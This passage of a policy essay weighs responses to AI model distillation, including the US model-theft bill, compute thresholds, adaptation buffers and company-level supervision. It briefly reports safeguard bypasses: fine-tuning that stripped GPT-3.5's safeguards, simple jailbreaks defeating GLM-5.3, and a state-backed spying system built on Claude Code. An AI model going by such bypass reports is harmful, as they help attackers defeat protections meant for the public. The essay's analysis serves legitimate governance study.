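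The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines its central term, "model extraction attack", as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve getting round access controls or location limits, using false or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms of service that forbid training other models on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume of queries, the coordinated use of many accounts, or timing that matches another model's development.

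Within 180 days of enactment, the government would have to determine which foreign entities had carried out such attacks and which had knowingly sold them access. The original text gave this job to the State Department, but the committee moved it to Commerce. Within 210 days, the government would report to Congress and publish guidance on defending against the attacks, with updated reports each year for three years. It would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The president could block the property of the firms identified but would not have to.

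A committee of officials would also have to vote on adding offenders, and any affiliates they own at least half of, to the Entity List. Read literally, the bill as introduced requires this vote only for attacks after the first assessment is complete. A firm that stopped before then could still face public listing and sanctions for earlier attacks, but the bill would not require a vote on its access to chips.

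The assessment would also have to estimate, as far as possible, how many attacks foreign entities attempted in the previous two calendar years. This would give Washington an official figure for at least part of the distillation channel. It would not cover American firms that distilled a rival's model or anyone who distilled from open weights, and companies would report attacks voluntarily. The whole programme would be cheap, at about $35 million through 2031 according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

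The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, when Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, whose House and Senate versions Congress was still reconciling in October. Unless it is enacted, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A Senate counterpart, the BLADE Act, has been with the Banking Committee since August. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, is one of the Act's sponsors (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026).

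### The companies' own interest

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, so sanctions on Chinese developers would help their business but hurt some of their potential customers. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, built a recent product on an open model from Moonshot. Anthropic and OpenAI also trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and are fighting lawsuits over it. Elon Musk, who owns a competitor, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

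The wording of H.R. 8283 makes the objection more serious. Suppose a Canadian start-up opens an API account in its own name, pays its bills, and trains a small model on the answers, although the terms of service forbid it. The bill as introduced would treat this as a model extraction attack and make the start-up an "entity of concern" for committing it. An AI company could therefore widen the reach of federal sanctions by rewriting its terms of service. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports legislation but would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That definition seems better, since it would still cover the campaigns that prompted the bill.

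Supporters acknowledge the commercial stake, but argue that income from customers pays for frontier research, and that rivals who don't pay for that research can undercut companies that do. On copyright, Just Security replies that web scraping did not involve tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that authors can sue American AI companies in American courts, whereas a Chinese laboratory is much harder to reach. Its main answer is that the government has its own reason to act, whatever the companies have done, because it needs to keep these abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems.

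This answers the question of motive well, but the evidence is still a problem. SCSP cites figures of tens of millions of exchanges with Claude, but labels them as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. China's foreign ministry calls the American claims groundless. Just Security sees the assessment in H.R. 8283 as a remedy, because officials would have to publish their own findings. But the officials would still depend heavily on what the companies chose to show them.

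### The facts the case depends on

The most important question is how much a student model gains from distillation. IAPS concedes that a teacher's answers can interact badly with the student's earlier training and sometimes bring no improvement. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own engineering. If the gain is small, the safeguards argument is weaker too, because most of what the unguarded model can do would be its maker's own work.

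The case for overseeing distillation also depends on it saving a laboratory a large amount of computing. If it mainly helps firms that already have plenty of chips, the chip controls still work and the loophole is narrow.

The policy depends on identifying distillers. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, compared separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", though he thought cooperation among the laboratories could help.

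Finally, penalties have to change what the laboratories do. Some Chinese technology companies set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of earlier listings, according to the risk intelligence firm Kharon. Even an effective penalty would come too late if a student model's weights were already public.

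## The case that computing power is still the real limit

Some researchers doubt that distillation weakens chip controls and training thresholds as much as American AI companies fear. They accept that abilities spread, but they think a developer still needs a great deal of computing power to build a leading model, however much it has copied from other models. Chips and large training runs, in their view, therefore remain the right things to count.

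### Why a student still needs chips

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, made this argument in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects in February 2026. Anthropic had just accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models.

After the initial training on text, a model usually goes through two more kinds of training. In one, it learns to imitate worked examples, and a teacher's answers are very useful for this. In the other, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt (by running the code it wrote, for example), and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

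The attempts need to be the model's own. Suppose a student model often drops a minus sign halfway through a long calculation. Its failed attempts show the error, so training can make it less frequent. The student may copy thousands of a stronger model's attempts and still drop the sign when it works alone, because those attempts don't contain the error.

Lambert writes that generating these attempts accounts for most of the computing used in reinforcement learning. The student's developer has to generate them on chips it owns or rents, because a teacher's API can't supply them. He concludes that restricting chip sales would have far more effect than restricting API access, which he thinks nobody could block completely.

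*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and argues that distilled data mostly provides a "cold start", meaning enough initial skill for some attempts to succeed, which developers can get in other ways. DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 model by reinforcement learning alone, with no starting examples, and it worked, though less efficiently. A developer could also pay experts to write down how they solve problems, as American companies do. On this view, Chinese developers distil because it is cheaper than hiring people, and losing access to Claude would not hold them back much. Zyphra also distils from other models, so the author knows the method well but has an interest in the method's reputation.

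Later in 2026, Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters less than it used to, because reinforcement learning now contributes more of a model's final performance. He also judges from the dates that distilling Anthropic's Fable probably had no effect on Moonshot's Kimi K3. If he is right, the distillation that the White House alleged in July did little to improve that model.

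But Lambert's own account includes some evidence against his view. He calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", because a developer that can't buy enough chips can buy answers that someone else's chips have produced. He also estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected enough text from Claude to improve their models meaningfully. Developers can also use a teacher model in reinforcement learning, to grade the student model's attempts. Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude this way, though Lambert considered the 150,000 exchanges involved too few to matter. He argues convincingly that distillation can't replace chips, but he leaves open how many chips it saves.

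Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates how much distillation narrows the gap in computing power between richer and poorer AI developers. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A technique narrows such a gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. New algorithms don't obviously do this, since rich developers invent and copy them too. Distillation does, and Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it, though it calls this a weak guess from patchy evidence. If distillation made a developer's computing go three times as far, for instance, a tenfold disadvantage would fall to a little more than threefold.

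There is better evidence that computing power matters at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to the computation used to train them. Across the whole sample, ten times as much computation would raise a typical score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

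Efficiency mattered much more away from the frontier. Some developers of smaller models matched others' performance with as little as 1/61 of the computation. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible reasons, so some of that advantage may come from distillation. Most of their data predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning that Lambert describes.

### The access effect and the performance effect

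The computing needed for a given ability also gets cheaper. Chips perform more operations per dollar each year, and better algorithms need fewer operations. Training a program to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time. Since this helps the largest investors too, they continue to reach new capabilities first.

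Suppose the cost of any given level of performance falls by three-quarters each year, close to the rate in the ImageNet example. A model with some dangerous ability, X, would cost $4 billion to train today. Three developers have fixed budgets of $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million for a training run.

| Year | Cost of a model with X | Who can afford it | What the largest budget buys, at today's costs |
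|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 billion | Nobody | $1 billion of training |
| 1 | $1 billion | The largest developer | $4 billion |
| 2 | $250 million | The largest developer | $16 billion |
| 3 | $62.5 million | The two larger developers | $64 billion |
| 6 | About $1 million | All three | About $4.1 trillion |

When the middle developer reaches X in year 3, the largest can train a model that would have cost $64 billion at the start, and may have found a more dangerous ability along the way. The time between any two developers reaching the same ability is

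T = log(B₁/B₂) / log(f)

where B₁ and B₂ are their budgets and f is the factor by which costs fall each year, here 4. A tenfold difference in budgets gives 1.66 years, or about 20 months. (The table shows two years because it checks only once a year.)

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. If the leading developer tests its models and reports what it finds, a government can use this time to restrict other things an attacker would need, such as laboratory equipment. The leader can also use its better models for defence, such as finding and fixing security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to concentrate on the largest investors, who are likely to see most new dangers first.

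The real lead could be longer than in the example, because leading developers have increased their budgets faster than others. They may also gain more from new algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For small training runs, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as runs get larger, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Their experiments used very small models, so the results for large runs are extrapolations.

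### Thresholds as a first filter

A compute threshold suits this approach because it picks out the developers most likely to reach a new ability first. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend it as an "initial filter" in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Cloud companies can help verify the figure without revealing the developer's secrets. A developer who cuts computation to stay under the threshold will generally get a worse model. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only to decide which models to examine further. Evaluations of a model's abilities would then help determine what safeguards it needs.

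They expected regulators to adjust the thresholds, possibly in either direction. Regulators could lower them as algorithms improve, because a capable model then needs less computation, or raise them if evidence shows that the models covered pose little risk.

They advised not counting the computation used for fine-tuning and other training after the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually used about 1 per cent as much as the main run. That advice is harder to defend now if reinforcement learning has become as important as Lambert thinks. The definition published by the New York State Senate counts reinforcement learning, and Cooley points out that this could push a model over the threshold even if its original training run fell short.

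Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, also propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training computation. They calculate that about 14 per cent more computation reduces a model's prediction error by 2 per cent, roughly the smallest improvement that one can reliably tell from chance. For distillation, they suggest that a law could either cover every student model whose teacher model exceeded the threshold or set the threshold ten times lower for distilled models, since distillation can save up to about nine-tenths of the computation.

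The distillation clause that New York removed from its law was a rule of the first kind. It applied only if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

Some of these repairs would still miss small students. The 8-billion-parameter student described earlier took a total of 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which is below even a European threshold lowered to 10²⁴. Its entire training would cost about $1 million on chips that run at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rent for an assumed $2 an hour. The distillation alone would cost about $70, so New York's original clause would not have covered the student either. A rule based only on the teacher's size would cover it, but regulators would have to find out which teacher the developer had used.

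Defenders of thresholds can reply that such a small student is much less dangerous than its teacher. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. The reply is reasonable for general ability, but a student might still copy one dangerous skill well.

### When second place is enough

Limiting who can reach an AI capability first does not limit who can reach it later, and for some dangers a later model is enough. Someone who wants help making a pathogen needs only a model capable of giving that help, even if better models exist.

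*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) mathematically compares a leader whose spending on computing grows exponentially with a developer whose spending stays fixed, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the share of a fixed set of tasks completed correctly, the gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing. On a measure without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the leader may stay ahead forever. A dangerous ability that only has to be good enough resembles a measure with an upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues also note that cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive closed ones in less than a year.

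The computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability can fall quickly. Mertens and colleagues found that the amount needed for a fairly low score on MMLU-Pro dropped 50-fold among major developers during the period they studied, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included smaller ones.

Falling costs also bring models below a fixed threshold. In the example, costs fall fourfold each year. If the price of computing halves every two years, the rest of that fall must come from better algorithms, which would cut the number of operations needed about 2.8-fold a year. An ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would then take 10²⁵ after a little over two years. Unless the state lowered it, California's threshold would cover the first developer to achieve the ability but miss many later ones.

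Copying can shorten the wait further. The basic model assumes that developers have only the abilities of models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax this assumption for published weights and stolen files, but they describe an API as access that the developer still controls. Distillation weakens that control. The 20-month gap in the example would shrink to about 10 months if distillation cut the second developer's cost by two-thirds, and it would disappear if the leader published its weights.

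Supporters of this position concede many of these points. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz expect "only a short window" before many poorer groups can reproduce a new ability, and claim overseeing large investors addresses the worst risks "at least for a time". Lambert writes in *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, that stopping Chinese developers from extracting data through APIs is important for keeping the American lead.

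Some dangerous abilities may appear first in smaller models. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. Training it took about 10²⁰ operations, roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that general models can also become dangerous without large training runs, for instance by using more computation when answering.

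### What would have to be true

The argument from reinforcement learning holds only if that stage remains important and continues to require a lot of computing power. Lambert and the Zyphra researcher both train models, so their agreement is some evidence, but neither gives a figure for how much of a leading Chinese model's ability came from reinforcement learning. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they impose new restrictions. If distillation reduced the computing needed several-fold, chip controls would keep much of their effect, but a tenfold reduction would cancel the advantage that Epoch AI describes.

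Watching the leaders also helps only if the critical period is long enough for someone to act. Twenty months might be enough to patch software or set up checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but ten might not be. Governments would have to hear about the danger near the start of that period, so the leader would have to find, recognise and report it promptly.

Finally, officials have to know where the computing power is. Lambert could be right that chips are the main limit on what Chinese developers can build even if export records badly undercount the chips those developers use. In that case, the official count would be a poor guide to what they could do.

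## The case for accepting diffusion and preparing for it

If costs keep falling, a dangerous ability will eventually reach people whom nobody supervises, even if governments shut out every distiller and watch every large developer. Some researchers therefore want to put more effort into limiting the damage an ability can do once it is common. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation and define it as reducing the expected harm "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". They proposed it to complement controls on developers, which they expected to become less practical as the number of developers grew.

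### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes two possible policy targets. One is the frontier, meaning the best model in the world at a given moment. Building that model takes so many chips that a government has some hope of finding whoever is doing it. The other is a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. The first model with that capability is expensive, but a couple of years later a high-end gaming chip can often run a model that matches it.

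Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, compares this with a world in which bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner calls the time between an ability's appearance in leading models and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Pilz and colleagues call nearly the same interval the critical period and use it to justify watching the largest developers. Toner cares more about what everyone else does before it ends.

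Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping a new ability private for a while, and better testing can start it sooner by showing which abilities are coming. Toner supports both and thinks chip export controls make sense for frontier targets. She objects to a regime meant to keep a fixed ability scarce indefinitely, because it would have to become more invasive each year while achieving less.

### What openness gives people

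Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) with the countries that could not train a leading model. The paper cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that rent out computing) in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, a health ministry can send its data to a foreign company's API or download a model that someone else trained. Downloading the model lets the ministry keep patients' records in the country and adapt the model to local languages.

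If governments restrict downloads without offering an alternative, Gomes expects demand to move to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers under laxer rules, where officials see less of it. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. The case shows that some people evade controls, but not how many were deterred, so it can't settle whether the loss of visibility outweighs the gain in safety.

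Gomes also argues that restricting release does not address the cause of harm, which is that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. In 2024 Qi and colleagues removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, with ten examples and at a cost of less than $0.20. Their experiment is a good reason to worry about closed models. It is weak support for treating open weights as no worse, because OpenAI can screen fine-tuning requests or withdraw the service, but nobody can control how a downloaded model is fine-tuned.

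Gomes also doesn't want open models to run wholly unsupervised. The paper proposes chips that can attest to what they are running, overseen by an international body somewhat like the nuclear inspectorate. Toner is pessimistic about using such features against terrorists but thinks they might help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

### China's reply to the distillation charges

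The Chinese government also appeals to openness when it answers American accusations. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of trying to protect a monopoly on computing power and data. The ministry said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It offered talks, but promised countermeasures if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese AI companies.

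China's Foreign Ministry attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The four companies named above did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

Moonshot employee Randy Xian had been more specific in July, after the White House accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. In a post quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), Xian wrote sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Lambert also found the accusation implausible given the timing, though the dates don't rule out help from the earlier Claude models that Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling in February.

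The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, but Washington does not dispute this. Washington objects to the use of false accounts and resellers, which neither ministry's reported reply addresses. The countercharge is also weak, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to build on. American companies value that access, and nearly 200 start-ups have urged Washington not to cut it off, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

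The case for preparation holds whoever is right about this. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), Toner accepted that the evidence of Chinese distillation was strong, but thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. She also credited their own innovation, and warned that American companies were exposed to hacking and theft by insiders. On that view, ending distillation would slow the spread of capabilities but not stop it.

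### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks and want it to become central.

The quadrant in the title comes from a chart of how people think about AI. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's harshest critics, take the technology's power seriously but pay little attention to the institutions and rules that determine its effects. Others understand those institutions well and want to preserve them as they are. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the quadrant that takes both AI's power and institutions seriously. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and they want to know, for example, whether drug testing can become faster if AI speeds up drug discovery. The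 essay announces their new research organisation, STABL, so it is more a statement of intent than a demonstration that resilience works.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their main precedent is computer security. When malicious programs began spreading across the internet, the response was to pay people who reported flaws, improve browsers and operating systems, and patch software more effectively, while keeping access to computers open.

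Automated tools for finding software flaws are a closer parallel. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks it. For years, such tools have been finding flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. They still became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

The precedent has limits, which Kapoor and Narayanan partly acknowledge. Attackers had the advantage for a while, and teenagers brought down major websites. An attacker can also use a new AI ability at once, while a hospital defending itself must first go through the slow organisational change that holds back ordinary businesses. The same slow change that Kapoor and colleagues expect to delay AI's effects on the economy will therefore also delay defences against AI-enabled attacks.

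Resilience is also hard to organise. A government can restrict a model with one order to one company, whereas preparation needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government is not known for doing this well. Some private money is available: the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for "societal resilience", according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

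### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

A recent case shows what defenders can do with a buffer of a few months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits (code that uses software flaws to break into systems) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave trusted defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). By early September the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities.

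Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker has repaired it and the people who use the software have installed the repair. An invented example shows how quickly the time goes. Suppose the buffer lasts 150 days. The developer needs 30 days to recognise the ability and give defenders access, software makers need 45 days to repair each flaw, and hospitals need 60 days to install the update. The time left for searching is

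150 − 30 − 45 − 60 = 15 days

Defenders may keep finding flaws after that, but some hospitals will still be exposed to them when the open model arrives. If the model's developer held the weights back for another 60 days, the search could last 75 days, five times as long. If hospitals instead installed updates in 15 days rather than 60, the search could last 60 days.

Much of the useful work therefore falls to people outside the AI companies. In the first weeks, the government would warn operators of hospitals, power grids and water systems about the attacks to expect, and help those without security staff. Defenders would start by searching the most widely used software for flaws. Security companies would build the new ability into products that small organisations already run. Operators would disconnect equipment that nobody can update, and rehearse working without their computers in case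 an attack succeeded. Toner suggests several of these measures, though she stresses that she is not a cybersecurity expert. Kapoor and Narayanan, who regard Glasswing as important but insufficient, would add bounties for flaws in products that technology companies don't make.

Zhipu lengthened the buffer a little by delaying release of the weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Zhipu also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic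 competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had separately judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

The early results are mildly encouraging. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56, but by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, a hosting company's blog post that draws on Lambert. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But this is only about a month of evidence, and victims may not know which model an attacker ran on private machines. It is also unclear how much Glasswing contributed, since the count of 10,000 covers flaws that defenders found, and users may have patched far fewer.

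### Biological weapons

A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute. A single successful biological attack could kill a great many people. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that a capable model running on local hardware would suit a group seeking biological weapons, because no outside provider could detect the misuse or enforce safeguards.

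Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker who has the information must still obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical laboratory skill. Governments can make those steps harder now by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. Toner would add stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens. These would help against natural outbreaks too.

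This answer works only while the physical steps remain difficult. If a model can coach a novice through laboratory work, practical skill becomes less of a barrier. Screening DNA orders also does little if one supplier skips it. When Toner wrote, she thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. She concedes that a buffer may be too short, and she is pessimistic about our chances if several such threats arrive within a few years. She also doesn't offer the strategy as protection against AI systems that escape human control.

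Her concessions are reasons to delay the most dangerous biological abilities for longer than others, but they don't make permanent restriction workable. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if restriction is the main defence, a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it and leave society unprepared.

### Knowing how much time is left

Hospitals can improve their security without knowing which model an attacker will use, but someone has to tell them what threats are coming and how urgent they are. Toner told the Senate that companies share what they know about AI progress when and how it suits them. She wants rules requiring them to disclose it to the public, the government or independent auditors, depending on how sensitive the information is. Results from testing models' hacking and biological abilities would go directly to the government.

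Such reports would show when a buffer starts, but its end is harder to detect. GLM-5.3 was easy to notice because Zhipu announced it and published the weights. The buffer could also end for some attackers without any announcement, if a firm distilled the same ability into a private model or a thief copied a leading model's weights.

Defenders could allow for this by assuming that an ability has spread as soon as a leading model has it. That is sensible for cheap measures such as installing updates promptly. For expensive ones, such as replacing old hospital equipment or stockpiling drugs, governments have to set priorities, and misjudging by a year when an ability will spread could waste a great deal of money or leave people exposed. Bank capital had a similar weakness before 2007. It could absorb losses from any cause, but supervisors set the required amount using a calculation that left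 out most of the risk in conduits.

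## The case for supervising companies and activities instead of models

Some researchers think governments should tie AI oversight to things that change more slowly than models, such as the companies that build them or the kinds of work those companies do. They think separate rules for each channel through which AI abilities spread, such as distillation, fine-tuning or rented chips, would always come late. Somebody has to notice a channel and lawmakers have to define it, and by the time the rule takes effect, developers may be passing abilities on in some other way. The researchers blame this delay on tying oversight to models, which change every few months.

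### The developer as a business

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, makes the fullest argument for supervising companies. Its sample law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Unlike the revenue tests in California and New York, this spending test does not depend on a training threshold. It would cover a company that spent $3 billion on AI research even if all its models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations or distilled from a rival's models.

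Supporters of supervising companies argue that no definition of what training thresholds measure stays settled for long. If a developer trains a model on text generated by another model, should the total include the computing used to generate that text? If a run crashes and restarts from an earlier copy, does the lost work count? If a regulated model produces a better design, and the developer uses it to train a smaller model below the threshold, do the same duties apply to the smaller model? Each question has several reasonable answers. States may choose different ones, and developers have a strong incentive to prefer those that keep them below the threshold.

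A law could apply to models with specific dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities, since finding one could bring them under the law. If the law instead supervised companies, a developer would report regularly on new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or running, and nobody would have to decide whether the latest update counted as a new model.

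Some dangers also come from the company as a whole. A thief might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage safety systems. A developer might own one model that works capably on its own but lacks secret information about pathogens, and a weaker one that has it. Neither may be very dangerous until somebody connects them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banks. A pill does not become riskier after it leaves the factory because of something the manufacturer does, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become unsafe overnight if the bank mismanages something else, so supervisors watch the bank. The bank comparison fits well for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Published weights are more like the pill, except that users can modify them, and supervising the developer after release does little about that.

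The paper leaves open what a supervised company would have to do. Requirements could range from publishing information to undergoing constant inspection, as nuclear plants do.

### Gains from outside the model

A second argument concerns what happens after a model is trained. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an AI system can improve while its underlying model stays the same. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

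Inference gain comes from using more computing to answer a question. With one such technique, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open Qwen3 model performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, a million tokens from the smaller model take about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations. This is a tiny amount compared with a training run, and training thresholds don't include it.

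Systems gain comes from the software around a model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Designs like this spread freely once people know how they work. In autumn 2025, a group backed by the Chinese state built an elaborate system around Anthropic's Claude Code for a spying campaign.

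Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer never had, such as classified data on pathogens or a government's private list of software flaws. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a government that provides a model with its secret weapons protocols. It also cites earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have.

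Developers test models before release, but they can't try every tool, budget and dataset that a user might add. One objection is that the underlying model still limits what users can achieve, since Big Sleep and similar successes mostly used leading models. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing models remains necessary. They reply, in an argument similar to the access effect, that more people can reach a dangerous level of capability as freely available models improve.

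Supervising companies and activities would extend oversight to companies that build powerful systems on other firms' models, AI agents that act with little supervision, and cloud providers. Google would share the burden of oversight with other companies, but it would also take on some of the new duties as a cloud provider.

### Risk across the whole sector

Before 2007, bank supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound. Macro-prudential regulators check whether many firms are exposed to the same danger at once. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes something similar for the AI systems that developers use internally.

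Developers, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous abilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, which would pass the reports to specialist teams with plans already prepared. The coordinator would also compare reports to find patterns that no single company could see, such as the same trick getting past the safeguards of two companies' models, or several companies crossing a danger threshold in the same period. It would also track what the companies have in common, including base models, training data, cloud providers and staff who move between them.

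Mehta also proposes a score for how much damage a misbehaving model could do, called effective compute-at-risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training computation. A measures how independently it can act and R how many users and systems it can affect, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the sector. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with an A of 0.5 and an R of 0.2, scores 10²⁶ × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10²⁵. If its developer connects it to many more systems and R rises to 0.8, the score rises to 4 × 10²⁵, and the developer has to add safeguards, such as outside audits or tighter limits on the tools the model can use. The developer would also have to do more if the model had undergone little adversarial testing or behaved erratically under pressure.

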